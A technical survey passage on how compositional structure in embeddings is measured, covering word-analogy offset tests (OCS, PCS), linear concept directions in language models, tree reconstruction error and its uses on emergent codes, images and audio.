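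Reversing the questions also tests whether offsets are equal, because equal offsets remain equal when both change sign. The question debugging : debug :: screaming : scream should therefore be as easy as debug : debugging :: scream : screaming. Reversal lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Several cities share a state, so their offsets cannot all agree. Accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, and sharing cannot explain that drop because each country has one capital. Across categories, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour control.

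When the controls are taken into account, vectors trained with a two-word window gave the most evidence of consistent offsets, even though they had the lowest overall accuracy. They scored 53%, and the nearest-neighbour control accounted for only 11 points of that. With a ten-word window, accuracy was 58% and the control reached 25%.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the analysis on BATS with GloVe vectors. Removing the exclusion lowered accuracy from 26.1% to 6.0% overall, from 59.5% to 10.5% for inflections, and from 8.2% to 0.3% for derivations. Accuracy also depended heavily on the cosine similarity between $b$ and $b^*$. The method found the right word 1.3% of the time when the similarity was below 0.1, and 85.5% of the time when it was between 0.8 and 0.9.

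That dependence doesn't prove that the offsets differ. Words that differ only in number or tense should be similar in every other respect, so a relation with a clean offset will often have close pairs. A smaller experiment by Rogers and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping marry : remarry as the second pair and changing only the first, using ten verbs with the prefix "re-". Only apply : reapply led to "remarry", while the others led to words such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the offsets of the first pairs must have differed. The margins were small, often a few hundredths in cosine similarity.

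The exclusion can also make the test too strict. In snow : white :: sugar : white, the right answer is one of the question words, so the method cannot give it. A low score also does not mean the vectors lack the information. Rogers and colleagues also tried LRCos, which trains a classifier to recognise the class of the answer, such as capital cities, and then picks a likely member of the class close to $b$. It reached 44.3% on BATS, and 44.7% when question words were allowed.

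Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, objected to the choice of questions. Every word in the original set appears in at least two of the four positions, which could not happen by chance with a vocabulary of 300,000. The answers come from only 905 words, and the third word of a question nearly always narrows the fourth to one or two candidates. Church reached 98.7% accuracy by exploiting these patterns. They show how unrepresentative the questions are, though nobody suggests that word2vec exploits them. Word2vec did much worse on analogies from the SAT, an American college admission exam. Church also found that only two of the ten words nearest to king − man + woman were feminine and singular.

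### Measuring the offsets directly

Fournier and colleagues drop the search for a nearest word and compare the offsets themselves. For a relation with $N$ word pairs, let $o_i$ now be the offset of pair $i$ scaled to length 1. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs:

$$\mathrm{OCS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} o_i\cdot o_j.$$

A high OCS can still mislead. If all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even France to Beijing. The pairing consistency score (PCS) corrects for this by comparing the true pairs with shuffled ones, in which each first word keeps its place and receives the second word of a different pair:

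$$\mathrm{PCS} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} P(c > c'_s).$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between two randomly chosen true offsets, $c'_s$ is the same quantity for the $s$-th shuffle, and $S$ is the number of shuffles, 50 in the paper. A PCS of 1 means that every true cosine exceeds every shuffled one, and 0.5 is chance level.

In a two-dimensional example, France is at (0, 0), China at (1, 0) and Canada at (3, 0), with each capital ten units directly above its country. All the true offsets are (0, 10), so the OCS is 1. One shuffle gives the offsets (1, 10) for France–Beijing, (2, 10) for China–Ottawa and (−3, 10) for Canada–Paris, whose pairwise cosines are 0.995, 0.924 and 0.883. These wrong pairs have an OCS of 0.93 because the countries are far from the capitals. If the capitals were only one unit above, the same wrong pairs would have an OCS of −0.07. The PCS is 1 in both cases.

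If we now move Ottawa one unit to the left, to (2, 10), the OCS falls only to 0.997, but some shuffled cosines now equal or exceed true ones. Counting ties as half, the PCS drops to 0.75. The PCS uses only the order of the cosines, so it can detect small but consistent differences but doesn't measure how parallel the offsets are. We therefore need both scores.

The results below are for word2vec vectors on BATS, averaged over the ten relations in each group. The permuted pairs are a separate baseline, in which the second words are reassigned at random within each relation.

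| Relations | Analogy accuracy | OCS, true pairs | OCS, permuted pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 69% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 16% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 20% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections have a real common direction, since the offsets of true pairs align much better than those of permuted pairs. For encyclopedic relations, most of the alignment remains when the words are paired incorrectly. Fournier and colleagues also combined first words from one relation with second words from another. Within the encyclopedic group, these meaningless pairs had an OCS of 0.260, higher than that of the real relations. The OCS fell to zero only when both words were random.

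Even for inflections, the offsets are far from equal. When many offsets of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.295, their mean accounts for about 30% of their squared length, and the other 70% differs between word pairs. For lexicographic relations, the shared part is about 3%. The additive model's parallelogram condition therefore fails by a wide margin, although offsets for inflections and derivations are much more similar in direction than expected by chance.

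The direct measures also rank embeddings differently from the analogy test. By PCS, Numberbatch, which adds knowledge from a database of facts to its word vectors, had the most consistent pairs of six embeddings in all four groups, scoring 0.924 for inflections. But it scored below word2vec on the analogy test in all four groups, with 36% for inflections and 6% for derivations.

Fournier and Dunbar later reaffirmed that word vectors encode some relations as directions beyond mere similarity, but left open how training produces them.

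### Concept directions in language models

A language model has an output vector for each word or word fragment (token), so we can also test whether its word pairs share an offset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses $\lambda(x)$ for the vector the model computes from the preceding text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the fixed output vector of token $y$. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. This is Skip-gram's formula, except that $\lambda$ depends on the whole preceding text instead of one word.

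Park and colleagues define a concept such as male⇒female by pairs of words that differ only in that respect. The concept has a direction if the offset of every pair is a positive multiple of one vector. This is weaker than the additive model, which also requires the offsets to have equal lengths. It has a practical consequence, because

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

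If all the offsets are parallel, a single direction in the text vectors determines the odds within every pair.

The ordinary cosine is not a safe way to check whether offsets are parallel. Multiplying all the $\gamma$ vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the $\lambda$ vectors by its inverse transpose, changes the angles but leaves every probability the same. Training therefore does not fix the angles. Park and colleagues choose an inner product under which concepts that can vary freely, such as language and gender, should be perpendicular. Under the further assumption that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

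$$\langle g, h\rangle = g^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,h,$$

which is the same as whitening the output vectors and then using the ordinary dot product. The assumptions allow other choices too, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for preferring this one. In LLaMA-2, a model from 2023, the ordinary product gave broadly similar results. In the newer Gemma-2B it did not reflect the meanings of the concepts, while the whitened one did.

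"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests a concept by setting one word pair aside, averaging the offsets of the other pairs, scaling the average to length 1 and projecting the left-out offset onto it. It repeats this for every pair and compares the projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the left-out pairs aligned with the average substantially better than the random pairs did for 26 of 27 concepts, including verb forms, capitals and translations between languages. The exception was thing⇒part, as in bus and seats.

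Leaving the pair out is essential with so few examples. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between $N$ offsets and their own mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac1N + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{OCS}}.$$

This is 0.14 for 50 perpendicular offsets, even though they share no direction, and 0.5 for four. Park and colleagues had only four pairs for pronoun⇒possessive and five for adjectives with "un-". Concepts have few pairs because both words must be single tokens in LLaMA-2. "Princess", for example, is two tokens and has no output vector of its own.

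Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, however, because neither word comes from the right group. Fournier and colleagues measured an OCS of zero for such pairs. If French words occupy a different region from English ones, even wrong translations will beat random pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the offsets of each concept are concentrated in one direction, but not that the correct pairs align better than shuffled ones. Testing that would require the comparison behind the PCS.

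Park and colleagues also used the directions to change the model's output. They took 15 openings such as "Long live the", for which the most likely next word was "king", and added increasing multiples of the male⇒female direction to the text vector. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" barely changed. By the formula above, the change in the log odds equals the multiple times the projection of the king–queen offset onto the direction. The experiment therefore shows that adding the direction can change the model's predictions, but it is not independent evidence that the word pairs share that direction.

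Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, remove the restriction to single tokens. They take differences between the model's internal activations instead of its output vectors, scale each difference to length 1 and add the scaled differences. This lets them test concepts that no pair of single words expresses.

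### Tests since 2025

Word arithmetic works better in some parts of a model's internal vectors than in others. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b, the vectors that the model passes between its layers. The nearest neighbour was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when the hidden states were first transformed with the weights of attention heads that copy the meanings of words. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. Using the weights of heads that copy the literal word helped with spelling-related sums such as coding − code + dance = dancing. These results suggest that word pairs can share an offset in part of the vector while unrelated information hides it in the whole. But nearest-neighbour accuracy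 can also rise when a transformation moves related words closer together.

Some researchers keep the older test because direct measures need more pairs. *[b] = [d]* (2026) applies vector arithmetic to speech models, where adding the offset from the sound "t" to "d" should turn "p" into "b". Few pairs of sounds share a feature, so testing offsets directly would have cut the number of analogies from 236 to 36 on one data set and from 468 to 112 on another. The paper therefore reports success rates as its main results and compares offsets in a secondary analysis.

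A relation can also be regular without a constant offset. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) fits each BATS relation in the language model GPT-J with a matrix that maps the internal vector of the first word to a vector for the second. The matrix alone approximated many relations between word forms well. Adding a constant vector mostly helped encyclopedic and other semantic relations more. A matrix has far more free parameters than a single offset, so a good matrix fit is weaker evidence of additive structure.

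Poor word pairs may explain some failures of the parallelogram. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave language models analogy problems that people had previously completed. Human judges rated the models' answers higher than people's, and the models' answers fitted parallelograms better. The researchers measured the fit in a separate word embedding space, so the result concerns the quality of the analogies, not the geometry inside the language models.

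The most recent of these tests, *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), examines the internal activations of larger models and uses a chance baseline. It uses steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a concept when added to its activations. The difference between two steering vectors in one domain, such as a profession, is treated as an offset and compared with the matching difference in another domain. Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions aligned better than their own baselines. The suggested reason is that professions are too alike. Steering vectors from different professions had average cosines of 0.70 to 0.78, nearly as high as the 0.84 to 0.87 within one profession, and other relations between them may obscure the one being tested. Between the study's other domains, the cosines were only 0.37 to 0.64. The main findings were consistent across a Gemma model,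 OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

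## Tree reconstruction error

Offset tests need pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, and most sentences, pictures and sounds do not come in such pairs. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposed tree reconstruction error (TRE), which does not need them. The evaluator describes the parts of each input, an optimiser searches for the component vectors that best reproduce the embeddings, and the remaining error is the score. The least-squares fit of the additive model works the same way, but Andreas leaves open how to combine the vectors and how to measure the error. TRE therefore also applies to embeddings that combine their parts by a rule other than addition, and to messages made of letters.

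### The definition

The evaluator chooses a distance and a composition function, and supplies a derivation for each input, which is a tree showing the input's parts and how they group together. For a picture of a red square, the derivation is ⟨red, square⟩, and for a red square next to a blue circle it is ⟨⟨red, square⟩, ⟨blue, circle⟩⟩. The parts at the leaves, such as "red", are the primitives. Andreas calls the source of the trees an oracle because the method takes them as correct and does not learn them.

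The distance $\delta(u,v)$ must be zero when $u$ and $v$ are equal and positive otherwise. The composition function, written $*$, turns two vectors into one. Each primitive $i$ has an unknown component vector $\eta_i$ in the same space as the embeddings. Working up from the tips of a tree gives its reconstruction:

$$\hat f_\eta(i) = \eta_i \ \text{ for a primitive } i,\qquad \hat f_\eta(\langle d,d'\rangle) = \hat f_\eta(d) * \hat f_\eta(d').$$

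The optimiser looks for the component vectors that bring the reconstructions as close as possible to the actual embeddings $f(x_i)$, where $d_i$ is the derivation of $x_i$:

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i),\, \hat f_\eta(d_i)\big).$$

The score of a single input is its remaining distance, and the score of a data set is the average over its $n$ inputs:

$$\mathrm{TRE}(x_i) = \delta\big(f(x_i),\, \hat f_{\eta^*}(d_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{TRE}(\mathcal X) = \frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{TRE}(x_i).$$

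A low score means the embeddings follow the trees closely. If the distance and the composition function are differentiable, gradient descent can search for the best vectors by adjusting them all in small steps that reduce the total error. It reaches the lowest possible total in simple cases such as least squares, but not always.

The four pictures in the first example have embeddings (4, 1) for the red square, (4, 3) for the red circle, (0, 1) for the blue square and (0, 5) for the blue circle. With addition and squared distance, TRE is the ordinary least-squares fit. Each residual has length 0.5, so each picture scores 0.25, and so does the data set. With plain distance, the data set scores 0.5, but the scores of the individual pictures are no longer unique. The optimiser can give each picture an error of 0.5, or fit three pictures perfectly and leave an error of 2 on the fourth. Both solutions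 have the minimum total error of 2. Scores for single inputs can therefore depend on where the optimiser stops.

A plain sum ignores the shape of the tree, but other composition functions do not. One that Andreas uses is $u * v = Au + Bv$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices that the optimiser fits along with the component vectors. Under this rule ⟨⟨a, b⟩, ⟨c, d⟩⟩ becomes

$$A^2\eta_a + AB\,\eta_b + BA\,\eta_c + B^2\eta_d.$$

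This is still a sum, but a matrix first transforms each component vector according to its place in the tree, so the same four parts in a different order give a different result.

### When the error is zero

The first of two remarks on the definition connects TRE to an older idea from formal semantics, which Andreas takes from the logician Richard Montague. Under this idea, a system of representations is compositional if $f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)$ whenever $x$ consists of the parts $x_a$ and $x_b$. According to Remark 1, TRE is zero for every input exactly when this equation always holds. If it holds, the optimiser can use the parts' actual embeddings as component vectors and make no error. Conversely, if every error is zero, each embedding equals its reconstruction, and reconstructions satisfy the equation by construction. Often the parts have no embeddings of their own, since no picture shows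 only "red". The fitted component vectors then take their place, and zero error means that some set of vectors satisfies the equation.

Remark 1 requires that only equal vectors have distance zero. Two of Andreas's experiments break this condition because they use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity and is therefore zero for any two vectors that point the same way. The embeddings of the four pictures would be exactly additive if (0, 5) were replaced by (0, 3), which points the same way. Their TRE with cosine distance is therefore zero, although they are not sums of component vectors. A low TRE with cosine distance supports only the weaker claim that sums of component vectors have the right directions.

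According to Remark 2, TRE can always reach zero if every input has its own derivation and the evaluator allows any composition function. The function can be a lookup table that maps the pair "red, square" to (4, 1), the pair "red, circle" to (4, 3), and so on. Different parts also need different vectors, or the table could have two answers for one pair. Such a table fits random embeddings just as well. The evaluator therefore has to restrict the composition function to a chosen family in advance, and TRE measures how well the embeddings fit that family.

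### Training dynamics and noun compounds

Andreas first used TRE to track a network during training. The network was given two coloured pictures of handwritten digits that shared a property, such as "digit 8 on a black background" or "green with heavy stroke", and classified whether a third picture shared it. It encoded the two examples as a vector $\theta$, and its answer depended on the dot product of $\theta$ with the third picture's vector. The derivation of $\theta$ was one or two attributes chosen from background colour, digit colour, digit identity and stroke type. TRE was computed with addition as the composition function and cosine distance as the distance.

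The experiment addressed Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky's information bottleneck theory, in which a network first learns to reduce its errors and then compresses what it has learned. The measure of compression is mutual information, which is how much $\theta$ reveals about the input pictures. Andreas suspected that the compression phase produces compositional vectors. Over ten training runs, TRE and mutual information rose and then fell together, with a correlation of 0.70. In the second half of each run, after mutual information had peaked, the correlation was 0.71.

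This fits the hypothesis, but TRE was also low at the start, when the vectors encoded little about the inputs. With a cosine measure, a low TRE may only mean that the vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction. Both quantities may have fallen late in training partly because the vectors had become more alike again. Andreas also points out that researchers dispute the method of estimating mutual information. The correlation pools measurements from many moments in the same ten runs, so the observations are not independent.

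The second experiment uses the scores of individual inputs. Some noun compounds, such as "graduate student", mean what their words suggest, while others, such as "gravy train", do not. Andreas trained 100-dimensional vectors on 250 million words of newspaper text with CBOW, a method related to Skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbours. Each compound counted as a single word during training and so received its own vector. The derivation of "polo shirt" was ⟨polo, shirt⟩, and single words were primitives. The composition function was again addition, and the distance function was cosine distance.

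Andreas compared the errors with human ratings of how literal each compound is, on a scale from 0 to 5. Compounds with higher errors tended to have lower ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.34. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. The correlation is weaker than these examples suggest, since the errors account for only about 12% of the variation in the ranking. Earlier work had found the same relationship using the words' own vectors, so the experiment mainly confirms that fitted component vectors give sensible results. Because cosine distance ignores length, the optimiser can also lengthen one word's vector without penalty, which gives that word more weight in its compounds. The fitted model is therefore closer to a weighted sum, with one weight for each word.

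### What a small error implies about distances

Researchers who study artificial languages often use another measure, topographic similarity, which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced in 2006. It is the correlation, across pairs of inputs, between how different the inputs are and how different their representations are. Andreas proves a result linking it to TRE.

The proof uses a distance between derivations, the tree edit distance $\Delta$. Replacing one primitive with another adds 1 to the distance, and deleting a branch adds the number of primitives on it. (The paper's formula for two primitives is printed the wrong way round, but the proof uses it in this sense.) So ⟨red, square⟩ is at distance 1 from ⟨red, circle⟩ and distance 2 from ⟨blue, circle⟩.

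Proposition 1 has three conditions. All component vectors lie within distance 1 of each other. Each also lies within distance 1 of the neutral element of the composition function, which for addition is the zero vector. Finally, two combinations are never further apart than their parts taken together:

$$\delta(u_1 * u_2,\; v_1 * v_2) \le \delta(u_1,v_1) + \delta(u_2,v_2).$$

Addition meets this last condition with any ordinary distance that does not change when both vectors shift by the same amount. If no input has an error above $\epsilon$, then any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with derivations $d$ and $d'$ satisfy

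$$\delta\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le \Delta(d,d') + 2\epsilon.$$

The first step of the proof is to show that the reconstructions of two trees are never further apart than the trees themselves. This holds for two primitives by the first condition. For larger trees, the third condition splits the distance into distances between branches, and the second covers a branch that exists in only one of the trees. Each actual embedding lies within $\epsilon$ of its reconstruction, so two embeddings can be at most $2\epsilon$ further apart than their trees. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the embeddings of a red square and a red circle, whose trees are 1 apart, can be at most 1.2 apart. The final step relies on the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. Cosine distance violates it, so the proposition does not apply to the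 two experiments above, which use cosine distance.

The bound requires similar inputs to have similar embeddings, but it also allows very different inputs to share an embedding. Andreas gives the example of arithmetic expressions represented by their results, where 2 + 2 and 7 − 3 have different trees but the same representation. A small TRE therefore does not guarantee high topographic similarity.

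### Low error from constant messages

Andreas's last experiment tests the common belief that artificial agents need a compositional language to communicate about things they have not encountered before. A speaker network sees two objects, each with a colour and a shape, and sends a message of four characters from an alphabet of 16. A listener network reads the message and has to name the objects. Both networks receive a reward of 1 if every attribute is right and a partial reward if only some are. The characters have no preset meaning, so the networks have to develop a code through training. Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs from random starting points and withheld a third of the possible object pairs for testing.

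Plain addition would assign the same message to a green square with a blue triangle and a green triangle with a blue square, so Andreas used the rule $Au + Bv$ here. Each message is represented as a table of zeros and ones with a row for each position. The matrices $A$ and $B$ can move characters between positions but cannot change one character into another. The distance between two messages is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in their tables.

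Codes with lower TRE had a smaller generalisation gap, the difference in reward between familiar and new objects (r = 0.50). This seems to support the common belief that compositional codes generalise better, but these codes also earned lower rewards overall (r = 0.57).

Andreas attributes the second correlation largely to speakers with trivial strategies, such as sending the same message whatever they see. A constant message has a TRE of zero, because the optimiser can use the message itself as the component vector for every primitive and set both $A$ and $B$ to half the identity matrix. Every combination then reproduces the message exactly. The listener can only guess, so the two networks get an equally low reward on familiar and new objects and show no generalisation gap.

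Constant messages probably don't fully explain the correlations. Among the pairs that earned more than 0.5 on new objects, they were still 0.60 with the gap and 0.38 with the reward. A speaker that ignores only some attributes would produce a weaker version of the same effect, because it encodes less and its messages are easier to reconstruct.

The problem arises because TRE, unlike R², does not account for the spread of the embeddings, so nearly constant messages score well just because they are alike. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) uses a different correction, dividing the TRE for the real attributes by the TRE for random ones.

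Andreas also searched the 100 runs for codes that generalised about equally well despite different errors, and presents two:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| TRE | 4.30 | 2.96 |
| Reward on familiar objects | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Reward on new objects | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Neither code is easy to read. In Language A, "oopp" stands for both a red circle with a blue circle and a red circle with a blue square. In Language B, "jbjj" stands for a red square with a blue triangle or a blue star, and "jbbb" stands for a red square with a blue circle or a blue square. Language B is more regular by TRE, yet the two gaps are almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.16. So a code with a high TRE can generalise about as well as one with a much lower TRE.

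The error of 4.30 is puzzling. A message of four characters is a table with four ones in it, so setting every component vector to zero would give a lower average error of 4. Either gradient descent stopped before reaching the minimum or the encoding has some feature that the paper does not describe.

### Codes that are more than a list of parts

In the simplest compositional codes, each attribute has its own symbol and a message lists the symbols. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, call this trivial compositionality. In such a code, the message for "blue circle" picks out whatever is both blue and a circle. Much of natural language is not trivially compositional. For example, a "good cook" is someone who cooks well, not someone who is both good and a cook, and the word "not" doesn't name a set of things.

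They wrote nine codes by hand to test which measures detect such cases. Most codes describe an object that has one of 25 colours and one of 25 shapes.

| Code | How it works |
|---|---|
| Trivial | One letter for each colour and one for each shape |
| Order-sensitive | The same letters serve for both, so "d" means blue in first place and square in second |
| Negation | "x" means box and "!x" means circle, so a blue box is "ax" and a blue circle is "a!x" |
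| Context-sensitive | The message gives the colour, the shape or both, depending on what the receiver needs |
| Rotated | With colours and shapes as numbers $c$ and $s$, the symbols are $c-s+10$ and $c+s$ |
| Entangled | The symbols are $c-s$ and $c+s$, starting again from 0 after 9 |
| Diagonal | One symbol gives $c+s$ and the other gives the position among objects with that total |
| Holistic | Each object has its own arbitrary message |
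| Random | Each letter is random, so two objects may share a message |

The first code is trivially compositional, the last two are not compositional, and the six in between are compositional in a more complex way. Korbak and his co-authors scored all nine with seven measures, including topographic similarity and the accuracy of a newly trained receiver on unseen objects. Most measures gave the trivial code a high score and the last two low scores, as they should. But most also gave low scores to the six complex codes, or gave high scores only to the simplest of them, such as negation. Only TRE, with the composition function $Au + Bv$, rated all six as highly compositional.

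Plain addition performed about as well as the fitted matrices, which is surprising for codes such as the rotated one. It worked because of how Korbak and colleagues measured the error. Their reconstruction gives every possible symbol a score at each position of the message, and the error is the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct symbol has by far the highest score. Suppose that the correct first symbol is $t = c - s + 10$. Let the vector for the colour give each symbol $k$ the score $2k(c+10) - k^2$, and let the vector for the shape give it $-2ks$. The sum is

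$$2kt - k^2 = t^2 - (k-t)^2,$$

which is highest when $k = t$. Addition therefore always picks the right symbol, although the message itself, written as zeros and ones, is not a sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. With squared distance the same code would have had a substantial error. The success of TRE in this comparison depends on the distance as well as on the composition function.

Korbak and colleagues also tried a third composition function, which replaced the matrices with a neural network of 50 hidden units. TRE became low even for the random and holistic codes, which have no structure, but was high for the context-sensitive code, which does have structure. The network was flexible enough to memorise the messages, much like the lookup table of Remark 2.

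A fixed limit on the composition function can keep it from memorising the combinations it is fitted to. Another remedy is to score the fit on held-out combinations, which a memorised table cannot predict. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) observes that studies with unrestricted networks in effect measure how well the composition function generalises to new inputs, and that this indirectly measures how simple the function is.

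*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications on the codes that artificial agents develop, lists the free choice of distance and composition function among TRE's strengths. It lists as drawbacks that TRE needs correct derivations and ready-made embeddings of the parts, for example from word2vec. However, Andreas's definition does not require ready-made embeddings, because the optimiser finds the component vectors from scratch.

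### Uses on images and language models

*Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) was one of the first papers to apply tree reconstruction error to pictures, and it stayed close to the original method. It fitted a vector for each primitive and a rule for combining the attributes of an object, then averaged the object vectors to represent the scene. Embeddings learned from pictures and text together reflected the objects better than those learned from pictures alone.

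Later studies often keep the name but change the method. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes the vectors of the parts from the language model and fits only the composition function. *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations* (Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for images. A wavelet transform splits a photograph into a blurred version and three pictures that hold its horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. The four pictures add up exactly to the original. The researchers passed each one through a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and tested whether the four vectors also add up to the vector of the original.

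A plain sum failed at every layer they examined. A sum with learned weights came much closer, and they conclude that the last layer is approximately compositional for these parts. However, they chose the weights so that the network's classifier would give the same answer as for the original photograph, which is a looser requirement than matching the vector. The blurred picture also looks much like the original, so a weighted sum could do well by relying almost entirely on that part. Only an improvement over the blurred picture alone would show that the details contribute.

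*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) uses a related measure called homomorphism error. An and Du trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice" and "look then walk", then fitted functions that predict the internal vector of a whole expression from the vectors of its parts. When they added meaningless words to the training commands, the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on longer, unfamiliar commands (R² = 0.73). Training the models to reduce the error also raised their accuracy (p = 0.023).

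These results are hard to interpret as evidence about composition, because this measure defines the "whole" as the average of its parts. For "jump twice", the target is half the vector for "jump" plus half the vector for "twice". A function that receives both vectors could reach zero error in any model by averaging them, even if the model represented the commands in no systematic way. The error therefore does not test whether the model builds wholes from parts. Any remaining error must reflect something else, such as how quickly the fitted function learns to average or how large the vectors are, though it may still predict accuracy.

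### Uses on sound

Sound is a natural place to look for additive structure because the sound wave of a mixture is the sum of the waves of its sources. In *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026) built a version of TRE for audio, A-TRE, and tested it on synthetic scenes with one to four sources. Each source has a timbre, pitch, repetition rate and loudness, with eight possible values for each. A-TRE represents each source as the sum of four fitted vectors, then combines the sources with a one-layer transformer. They fitted it on 8,000 scenes and scored it on 1,000 new ones by cosine similarity, so here a higher score means a better fit.

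Seven audio networks had A-TRE scores between 0.87 and 0.99, while random vectors scored 0.00. The same study includes an offset test, which adds the same sources to two different scenes and compares the two changes in the embedding. The seven networks scored only 0.26 to 0.41 on that test. AudioMAE had the highest A-TRE, 0.99, but its offset score was 0.41. If its embeddings were nearly exact sums of source vectors, the offsets would have agreed far better.

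Part of the difference comes from the transformer, which can combine sources in ways other than addition. Another part probably comes from cosine similarity, which would be higher if the embeddings shared a large common vector. The random vectors have no common part, so comparing against them cannot detect this effect.

Another baseline in the study shows how much A-TRE depends on the choice of parts. Chen and colleagues reduced each recording to 768 numbers by simple downsampling. The result is almost exactly the sum of its sources, and it scored 1.00 on the offset test, but its A-TRE was only 0.23. The evaluators had chosen pitch and loudness as the parts, and the wave of a single source is not the sum of a vector for its pitch and a vector for its loudness.

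Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, used real recordings, plain addition and stricter baselines. They labelled each recording with the sound sources in it, such as speech or birdsong. They averaged the embeddings of all recordings with the same set of labels, fitted one vector per label, and added these vectors to predict the averages for held-out sets of labels. They describe this as following Andreas's framework, though it differs in scoring only held-out combinations.

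One baseline permutes the labels. The other predicts from the training combinations whose labels overlap most with the held-out one, without adding component vectors. The table gives results for FSD50K, a collection of sound clips, with about a fifth of the combinations held out. Relative error is the length of the residuals divided by the length of the embeddings.

| Model | Measure | Additive | Permuted labels | Label overlap |
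|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | Cosine similarity | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| CLAP | Relative error | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| HuBERT | Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| HuBERT | Relative error | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Relative error | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, have much higher cosines and lower errors than CLAP, a model trained on many kinds of sound and text descriptions of them. Without the baselines, the speech models would wrongly rank above CLAP. Permuted labels do almost as well as addition for the speech models, and label overlap does better. CLAP is the only one of the three for which addition beats both baselines, but its lead over label overlap is small, and its relative error of 0.78 leaves most of each embedding unexplained.

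The comparison may be a little unfair to the speech models. The fits on FSD50K had no separate term for the mean embedding, so the label vectors had to supply the large part that the embeddings share, and the sum for a clip with more labels included more of it. Xue and colleagues subtracted the mean on CHiME-Home, a smaller set of household recordings. HuBERT's relative error was 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for label overlap but no better than with permuted labels.

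### Who chooses the parts

All these versions need someone to name the parts. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) object that TRE and similar measures therefore make compositionality depend on outside labels or on a restricted way of combining them. They propose to look for structure by compression. Their measure is the extra information that someone who already has the best models of the parts would need to specify the model that gives the shortest description of the whole. It is high when the parts share a pattern that only becomes worth describing once they appear together. No program can compute the exact value, so they approximate it for strings and images.

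The 2024 paper on complexity had already applied a similar idea to learned representations. It allows any composition function but penalizes complex ones, so a lookup table for thousands of inputs would count as a poor explanation even though it makes no errors. This deals with the problem in Remark 2.

The objection is weaker when the question is about particular parts. If we ask whether an embedding is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, we have already named the parts, and a low error on held-out combinations shows that it is. A high error is more ambiguous because, as the downsampled recordings show, an embedding can be almost perfectly additive and still have a high error if the evaluator divided the inputs into the wrong parts.

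## Predicting phrase vectors from word vectors in transformers

Computing tree reconstruction error involves fitting a vector for each part. Transformers allow another test, because they can embed "book", "store" and "bookstore" as three separate inputs. The vectors of the parts are then known, and only the composition function has to be fitted.

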